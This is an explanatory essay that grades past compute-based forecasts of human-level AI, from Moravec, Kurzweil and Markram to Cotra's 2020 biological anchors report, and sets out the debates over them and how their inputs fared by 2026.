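### Moravec in the 1970s

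In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976), then a student at Stanford, argued that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too slow. Their standard machine, the PDP-10, ran at roughly 1 MIPS, so his claim implies that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second.

A later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), reaches the factor of a million in two ways. The first uses Moravec's estimate that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. The second treats 40 billion neurons as switches that can each change state every millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second, compared with 8.5 million for the PDP-10. The ratio is nearly five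 million, though Moravec described it as about a million.

The requirement was low but not absurd. It is a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's range, and about a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3.2 needs to produce one stream of text.

Moravec's hardware forecast was much worse. He had found that the price of an electronic switch fell tenfold every five years, but he expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five because cheap processors were about to reach the mass market. Another tenfold fall in the five years after that would make computing a thousand times cheaper by 1988. He also thought that $1,000 already bought a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so by 1988 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s.

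By Moravec's later account, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought a thousand PDP-10s, not a million. Part of the error came from his starting price, which covered only a small processor and some memory bought in bulk. At the rates Nordhaus measured, the price of computing took until about 2000 to fall by the missing factor of a thousand, so the forecast date was about twelve years too early. The capability claim was also wrong, since nobody had human-level machines in 1988 or 2000.

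Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was sceptical. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also thought that existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough, although he allowed that the shortest path could include Moravec's millionfold increase. McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were inadequate. But Moravec looks closer to the truth about how much computing power it would take, because generating one stream of text with DeepSeek-V3.2 takes the equivalent of about seven million PDP-10s.

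### How the estimate rose

In 2004, Moravec described how his estimate had changed. His first figure, 10^12, came from comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In the 1980s and 1990s, he based his estimates on the retina, which gave 10^13 and then 10^14.

His forecasts look better in his own account than in the essays. He recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach 10^12 in about ten years for a few billion dollars. He also recalled that by the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer with enough power in about twenty years. He did not mention the million-dollar machine of 1988.

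Between the 1978 essay and the 1998 paper, his forecast date moved more than thirty years later, but he had also raised the computing requirement by a factor of 100 and cut the budget from $1 million to $1,000. The higher requirement adds 6.6 doublings of computing per dollar, and the smaller budget adds another ten. Together they add 17 years to the forecast if computing per dollar doubles every year and 33 if it doubles every two. The later date therefore doesn't by itself show that hardware fell three decades behind his expectations.

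Moravec's 1988 forecast, in his book *Mind Children*, has the best hardware record of the three. It called for ten trillion operations per second, which *The Universal Robot* describes as ten thousand times the speed of a Cray 2, then one of the fastest supercomputers. Moravec expected a $10 million machine to reach that speed before 2010 and a personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2004, six years early, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over ten trillion operations per second. By 2025, five years early, a share of an H100 worth $1,000 had passed the same mark.

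### Converting 100 million MIPS

Whether the 1998 forecast came true depends on what counts as an instruction. Moravec predicted that a cheap machine would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and he based his MIPS ratings on benchmark programs for general-purpose processors. A modern desktop processor with 16 cores, running at 5 gigahertz and completing three instructions per clock tick in each core, would reach 240,000 MIPS, about 1/400 of the forecast.

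Moravec's forecast does much better on graphics chips, and his date was right for their arithmetic speed. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, $1,000 worth of H100 provides 38 million MIPS, and at current rates $1,000 will buy 100 million in about 2028. Gaming cards are better value. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, launched at $999 in 2025, peaks at about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and about twice that with 16-bit numbers on its matrix units. Adjusting for inflation also makes the forecast look better, because $1,000 in 1998 is worth roughly $2,000 today.

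Moravec's forecast was right partly because the industry moved to graphics chips, a kind of hardware he had not expected to prevail. Dan Clemmensen, commenting on the 1998 paper, pointed out that it assumed a general-purpose computer and suggested adding reprogrammable chips that perform specialised operations very quickly. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, but thought the advantage might be fleeting, as it had been for modems. Graphics chips, however, became programmable and kept their advantage.

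His stated growth rate, a doubling of computer power every twelve months, was also too high. At that rate, a good machine would have gone from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS around 2016. His forecast of the 2020s left room for the slowdown that followed, though he did not give that as a reason and thought progress might speed up further.

The forecast failed for memory. His ratio of one megabyte per MIPS requires 100 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 1,250 H100s costing over $30 million. Ordinary memory chips are much cheaper, but $1,000 still buys less than one terabyte.

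It is still uncertain whether 10^14 was the right requirement. It is within Carlsmith's range, but is a tenth of what he thought was probably enough. In 1998 Anders Sandberg estimated 10^16 based on the cortex, assuming 10^8 groups of about 100 neurons, with each group linked to 1 percent of the others and 100 spikes per second on each link. If that is the requirement, the $1,000 machine would arrive around 2040. But Sandberg's method also gives 10^14 if each link carries one spike per second, which is closer to what the cortex can sustain.

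### Moravec's robots

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power gradually floods. Arithmetic and memorising lay in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998, he expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years. In a magazine article the next year, he forecast that a freely moving machine would have human intellectual abilities by 2040, and that robots would surpass people well before 2050.

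Moravec got much of the order right. In late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish programming tasks that would take a professional a day or more. Robots lag well behind. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities and robots can handle parts in factories, but no robot on general sale can reliably do the housework in an unfamiliar home. But Moravec was wrong to group social interaction with walking and handling objects, because machines could converse fluently on almost any subject long before they could clear a table.

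He also made a forecast for an earlier date, which can be used to test whether capability follows hardware. He wrote that by 2010, robots as big as people would have the abilities of a lizard and would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He thought this would take 5,000 MIPS. A $1,600 laptop already had more than 500 MIPS in 1999, and at Nordhaus's growth rates affordable computers passed 5,000 MIPS by about 2003. The hardware was available early, but the robots had not arrived by 2010 and are only now becoming plausible.

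Either lizards need far more computing than Moravec thought or the necessary programs didn't exist, and probably both are true. Current robots use learned models that need much more than 5,000 MIPS to run, and even more to train.

It is too early to judge the 2050 forecast. By his figures, enough computing power to match a person may already be affordable, but he always allowed time for commercial development of the robots. Recent progress makes 2050 look reasonable, and perhaps too late for tasks that do not need a body.

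### Whether progress follows researchers' hardware

Moravec attributed AI's disappointing progress to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. By his account, researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Their budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. Once workstations could hardly get cheaper, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

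In March 1998, Hanson asked whose computer mattered for progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the most powerful computer available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that its power had not grown either. Hanson thought some researchers had used much faster machines before 1990.

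Moravec replied that AI researchers had never been able to afford a serious supercomputer, and that the special machines they did get were hard to use. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a parallel computer with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer gave 20. He said firing 99 percent of researchers would give the rest a hundred times more computing, or a lead of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent.

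Hanson also suspected that the examples were unrepresentative. Progress in chess, vision and speech had tracked hardware, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the main limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had, and Hanson asked why faster processors would help with those. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge.

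Moravec eventually offered a small model with 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. The model assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year, so each researcher has enough computing power in year 20. If the funder fires half of the researchers and doubles the computing power for the rest, the date moves to year 19, though the saved salaries would in fact be enough to triple it. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough by year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error.

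Hanson pointed out that the model did not include this trial and error. It needed a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers could carry out with given computers. Without one, nobody could use the model to decide how to divide a budget between people and machines. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but maintained that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

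The record since 2010 supports Moravec's main point. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and abilities that had stalled for decades have improved with it. This includes the fields Hanson described as limited by knowledge, because training can extract knowledge from terabytes of text. The division between the two kinds of field therefore mattered less than either man assumed. But faster chips alone were not enough, because people first had to write that text and put it online.

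The biggest advances have come from the largest training runs, at a few companies that give their researchers far more computing power than anyone else, which answers Hanson's question about whose computer matters. Hanson had described nearly this arrangement to challenge Moravec's logic. Moravec conceded that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power. In the paper, though, he had argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were so cheap. Companies now spend billions because they can copy a trained system and sell its work to millions of customers.

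Moravec anticipated half of that argument. He expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to train programs that their makers would then copy into many robots. He was right about the approach but underestimated the computing power it would take. Training GPT-4 in 100 days would require a sustained speed about 23,000 times the 10^14 operations per second that he allowed for a brain.

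### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts assume a higher computing requirement and faster hardware growth. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He assumed 200 signals per second at each connection, an unrealistic rate that he used again in his 2005 estimate. At one signal per second, his count of connections gives 10^14 calculations per second, the same as Moravec's estimate.

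Kurzweil expected a desktop-priced machine to reach the figure by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 with its fastest processor and reached 11 teraFLOP/s, about 1,800 times too slow. The comparison is harsh because the iMac's price includes a screen and a case. NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card offered about the same speed for $699 in 2017, but even at that price, computing power per dollar was roughly 200 times lower than he had forecast.

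The forecast date for the $1,000 brain changed in the following years. Edge's *The Singularity* quotes Kurzweil as expecting $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about twenty years. A timeline in Computerwoche gives 10^16 in 2020 and a computer simulation of the entire human brain in 2025. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, has $1,000 buying 10^16 around 2023.

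The appendix gives the formula behind that date:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent in this formula itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, unlike in an ordinary exponential trend. The formula implies about 4.9 × 10^10 in 2005 and 10^16 in 2023, an increase of roughly 220,000-fold, or one doubling a year on average. In the introduction to his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. That is a doubling every 1.3 years, which leaves the machine 20 times slower than the formula implies.

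He has recently given two different figures for the computing power a dollar buys. He told Science Friday that it bought 135 billion calculations per second, but in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he gives half a trillion. In both places he describes the increase since 1939 as 75-quadrillion-fold, which fits only the larger number. For $1,000, the two figures give 1.35 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, about 1/75 and 1/20 of the 10^16 he had forecast for 2023. A $1,000 machine that reaches 10^16 should arrive between about 2029 and 2035, depending on which figure is right and how fast progress continues.

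In the same interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil said he had estimated that matching human beings would take about a trillion calculations per second. That is a ten-thousandth of his 2005 requirement, and a $1,000 computer passed that level years ago. He may have been speaking loosely, but anyone grading his earlier forecast should not use this later, lower requirement to count its date as correct.

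### Human-level AI by 2029

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and that working models would follow soon after the data. He predicted that computers would then pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never compared how fast software and hardware were progressing, so his argument did not show that both would be ready by 2029.

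Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now seems likely to come true for intellectual work at a computer, but seems doubtful if it includes everything people do with their hands. People already often mistake language models for humans in short written conversations, and the models do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians. Kurzweil's bet with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a harder test, with two-hour interviews of each candidate, and is still undecided.

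Today's models came from training large neural networks on text, not from brain scans, the route Kurzweil described in 2005. He deserves some credit, because he predicted in 1999 that neural networks would use most of the world's computing by 2019. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome the limits of early neural networks. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Kurzweil credits cheaper hardware with making it practical in the mid-2010s, after computing per dollar had grown about 2.8-billion-fold since 1969.

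Kurzweil's forecast seems to have worked out partly because its errors cancelled. His hardware forecast was 20 to 75 times too high, but his requirement of 10^16 may also have been too high, since DeepSeek-V3.2 runs on less than a thousandth of that. Even if his $1,000 machine had arrived on time, it would have needed over 60 years to train GPT-4. Companies trained these models by spending vastly more than $1,000, which his price threshold didn't account for. His broader claim that falling prices would eventually make human-level AI possible was much better than his calculation of when they would.

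### Who does the grading

In October 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which covered several of his books and included 147 predictions for 2009. Luu, a programmer who has reviewed the records of well-known futurists, traces the widely repeated claim that Kurzweil is 86 percent accurate to this kind of count, which adds 12 partly successful predictions to 115 correct ones. Without those 12, the score is 78 percent.

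Outside graders have been harsher. Volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil* found them about evenly divided between right and wrong. A later group of 34 volunteers judged 105 of his statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results:

| Verdict on predictions for 2019 | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
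| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' comes from how the predictions were worded. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. They had not, but he could claim to be technically correct by counting the chips hidden inside other products. The volunteers also differed among themselves, typically by about one point on a five-point scale when marking the same prediction.

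A percentage also gives every prediction the same weight. The volunteers' highest-rated prediction for 2019, that a human underclass would still be an issue, counts as much as the predicted price of computing power equal to a brain's, which matters far more to whether Kurzweil's method works. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* found that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did better on software such as speech recognition and translation, even though his method extends hardware trends. Several of the software predictions came true only a few years before 2019, so a ten-year delay explains some of his misses, but not the many about virtual reality.

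### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and built detailed computer models of rat cortex. At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that a human brain could be built within ten years.

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly wanted machines that could do what people do, while Markram wanted to reproduce the brain itself. He said that simulating one of his detailed neurons took about one laptop. A laptop at the time could perform roughly 10^10 FLOP/s, so simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. This is close to the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s implied by the Fugaku run of a detailed mouse cortex, so his estimate was realistic for the model he had in mind.

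Hardware in 2019 fell far short of what the forecast required. Summit, the fastest supercomputer that year, had a peak of about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times too slow to run such a model in real time. LineShine, the fastest in 2026, is still hundreds of times too slow. A slower simulation would have needed less speed but the same memory and data.

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The project's researchers later modelled 4.2 million detailed neurons, also in rat cortex, and the project ended in 2024. That year, five years after Markram's deadline, Lu and colleagues' Digital Brain reached the number of neurons in a human brain, but its neurons were simple and randomly connected, so it may not count as a simulated brain. Nobody is close to simulating a human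 brain at the level of detail Markram himself set as the standard.

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and spent about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Markram lost his leading role the following year, and the project turned towards shared tools and data. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a research platform called EBRAINS, but not a simulated human brain. It also supported neuromorphic computers such as SpiNNaker, and its researchers built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures.

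Markram's forecast failed mainly because his team lacked the measurements that a brain emulation needs. AI companies matched many human abilities without copying the brain, so the success of language models does not make his predicted date correct.

### The forecasts people remember

Moravec, Kurzweil and Markram are not a random sample of forecasters. People remember forecasts that came from someone famous, got the date about right or failed spectacularly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases, including Kurzweil's. Readers can learn from such cases how arguments go wrong, but cannot use five famous predictions to estimate how often forecasts succeed.

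Forecasters can easily look accurate by luck. If thirty people each choose a year at random between 1990 and 2050, about five of them will pick a year in any given decade. Once AI succeeds in that decade, those five look perceptive and the other 25 are forgotten. The same selection can happen among one person's forecasts. People quote Moravec's forecast for the 2020s far more often than his forecast for 1988.

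*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) argued for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. That forecast has until 2033 and looks plausible. It used much the same method as Moravec's, comparing estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends, and drew on some of the same evidence. Because the two forecasts share assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and if both succeed, they should not count as independent confirmations.

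The few forecasts from computing power that people still quote probably make the method look better at predicting dates than it is. A fairer test would include every forecast published in some period, whether or not it came true. Volunteers did this for one author, Kurzweil, and rated 24 percent of his predictions for 2019 at least weakly true. He had given himself a score of 86 percent for his 2009 predictions. A complete list of computing-power forecasts might not do as badly.

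## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and how it fared

The fullest forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when a computer would be fast enough to run a mind, but Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train one, and gave probabilities instead of a single date. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

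### Why she estimated training compute

By Carlsmith's estimate, hardware fast enough to match a brain was already affordable in 2020, but the program was missing. Training was the most promising way to get one, so Cotra estimated how many FLOP a training run would take if researchers were limited to 2020 methods. Epoch AI, summarising her framework, describes compute as a measurable stand-in for the harder question of when such AI will arrive.

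For most of her anchors, the calculation is

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of training examples

A subjective second is as much thinking as a person does in one second. The effective horizon is how long a model has to act, in subjective seconds, before it gets useful feedback on how well it did. This is about one second for a model learning to predict the next word, but might be months for one learning to master unfamiliar jobs.

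Cotra assumed a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, which gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more examples, and she estimated that a tenfold larger model needs about six times as many. Her results imply roughly 10^14 examples. With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the total is

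10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

That is about 100 billion times the compute that went into GPT-3.

### The six anchors

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
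| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all ancestral brains | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

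A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 for the lifetime anchor because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, but was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job. She then ruled out totals below the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind had already used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She also discounted totals between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher totals. These two adjustments raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. She gave the anchor little weight because a large company could already have afforded a training run of this size, and would have had strong reason to try it.

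For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems like a nematode's were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She thought researchers could probably use less computation than this, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability than those in nature.

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of parameters in a brain-sized network. The genome anchor uses this figure as the parameter count and assumes a horizon of years, as if training had to search for a good genome and test each one over a lifetime. Cotra checked the idea on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Training one in 2020 would have cost under $3 million if genome-sized models were enough, and $200 million with an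 ordinary network. Nobody had built such a model, which was evidence against the lower estimate.

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Because natural selection had tested that ability over whole generations, this favoured a horizon of months or years. But people can judge a step before they know its final results, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected such shortcuts to reduce the need for long horizons but not remove it.

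Cotra treated the anchors as seven rival hypotheses and took a weighted average of them, which makes the overall estimate extremely wide. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, written in April 2020 about a draft, questions this inclusive approach. The anchors contradict each other too much to be treated as separate measurements of one quantity, which the usual statistical method would combine into a narrower estimate by giving the most precise ones more weight. Averaging the anchors also does not improve a bad one.

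### How the inputs give a date around 2050

The estimate of required FLOP took up most of the work. To turn it into a date, Cotra made three further assumptions:

- **Hardware:** a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and this would double every 2.5 years.
- **Spending:** the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.
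- **Algorithms:** better methods would halve the required compute every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a ceiling. For the medium horizon, she assumed two years and a ceiling of 1,000-fold.

A simplified version for the medium-horizon anchor, with American GDP starting at $21 trillion and growing 3 percent a year, looks like this:

| Year | Cost of largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
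|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2052 | $540 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 |

The lines cross in about 2044. Her overall median is later, about 2052, because she put a quarter of the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which need at least 10^34 FLOP even with all the algorithmic progress she allowed, and another tenth on the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. She rounded the median to 2050 and thought plausible medians ran from 2040 to 2080. When she posted the work as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

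### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. Her most important change was to what the system had to do. She had pictured one that could do almost any scientific job that doesn't need a body, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could develop the rest. This would take a smaller model, and probably a shorter horizon, since many programming experiments give quick results.

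She also gave significant weight to simply scaling up language models, with a horizon of about one second. She had also found that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low. At her assumed rate of hardware progress, it would take about eight years to make up that difference, or less if spending and algorithms were improving too.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thought that no revision of the numbers could fix the approach. Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the computing needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know. A forecaster can graph the supply of computing, but can't graph future knowledge and has no formula for how much computing each level of knowledge requires. The brain is one data point about how much computing evolution needed, and evolution's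 methods were quite unlike an engineer's.

He compared the method to forecasting AI from energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI arrives when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know chips and neurons use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we understand it less.

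A 2022 finding from DeepMind illustrates his point. For a given amount of training compute, smaller models trained on more data perform better, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. But Cotra's method set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size would need more data than she had thought, so she counted the finding as a reason to expect transformative AI slightly later.

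Yudkowsky also thought the forecast was predictably too late, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less compute instead of waiting thirty years for enough compute to become affordable. He found Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress inadequate. If better methods only halve the required compute every two or three years, he argued, then someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, which he found absurd. He also noted an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra had. He acknowledged in the essay that his own forecast from 1999 had been for 2020.

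### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had already agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, valued the method for setting a likely latest date for transformative AI. He argued that if training a brain-sized model by brute force becomes affordable by some year, transformative AI is likely by that year, because a cheaper route would only bring it forward.

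Treating the biological estimate as a late limit answers much of Yudkowsky's argument, but the number readers took from Cotra's work was a median, which is a best guess rather than a limit. Yudkowsky made two separate claims. He argued that the biological estimate gives very little information about when AI will arrive, and he also thought, based on his own view of the field, that Cotra's dates were too late. Someone can accept the second claim without the first.

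Other defenders argued that comparisons with nature work better than Yudkowsky allowed. Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy for the same job. If this gap is fairly regular, the brain gives a rough idea of what engineers will need. A researcher commenting on Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) defended the method on these grounds as the least bad one available, but admitted that the evidence for a regular gap was an eight-page document.

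### The record by 2026

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so her date could still be right, but we can already check the inputs to her forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks them using figures from John Crox, who had graded a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Growth in spending and the fall in the price of a FLOP were both close to the forecast. This was a considerable success, since few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on today's scale. Cotra did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year. It was about 200 percent, so each year the same result took a third as much compute as the year before.

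According to Alexander, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year in the model. In reality, training compute alone grew that fast, and better algorithms brought the total to 10.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap.

### Why the figure for algorithms was too low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012, on a standard set of photographs. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

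That is a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered it to 30 because researchers had worked directly on that test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. She also thought such a system might need separate advances in language, vision and movement. Both reasons were sensible, but she should have raised the figure. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements. Matching a 2012 network was an easy task by 2019, while the most advanced language models had far more room to improve. About a third of her error, again on a logarithmic scale, came from lowering the figure, and the rest came from the choice of task.

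Some readers had noticed this weakness. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) objects that Cotra had spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluator Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for rates such as algorithmic progress. With a range for that rate, the forecast would have given dates around 2031 more than a 10 percent chance.

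### The corrected median

Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the later version of the model, and its median moved to 2030. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer for Cotra's original anchors. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and finds the year in which effective compute reaches each anchor's median:

| Anchor | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
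| Human lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

With Cotra's weights, the overall median falls at about the medium-horizon date, so correcting the growth rate moves it from 2040 to 2031. Her published median was 2052, twelve years later than 2040, because she assumed growth would slow as spending ran into limits and algorithms reached their ceilings. At threefold a year, algorithms would have reached the full 1,000-fold improvement she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor by late 2026, and they are still improving, so her ceiling on algorithmic progress was wrong as well. Alexander concludes that getting one parameter wrong can ruin a whole forecast.

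Her limit on spending may still prove right. The 10.7-fold column assumes that training budgets keep growing at their recent pace. They can hardly do so far into the 2030s, so the column's later dates are probably too early.

### A wrong input or an unsound method

Alexander leans towards thinking that Cotra's method was basically sound. She expected AI to improve smoothly as effective compute grew, and so far it has. Yudkowsky thought a paradigm shift was likely, but none has come. The closest thing since 2020 was the discovery, around 2024, that models do better when they reason at length before answering, and Alexander thinks this was too small to explain the forecast's error.

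The corrected date of 2030 is weaker support than it seems, because the many forecasters who now expect a similar date formed their expectations by watching the same trends that Crox put into the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out and getting a median of about 2030. One critic answered that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the result.

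The table supports Yudkowsky's point that almost any very large number in place of the biological ones would have given a date around 2030. The short- and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten million, but at the actual growth rate, effective compute gets from one to the other in only seven years. The record since 2020 is therefore good evidence for extrapolating effective compute, but it hardly tests whether the brain is a good guide to how much compute is needed.

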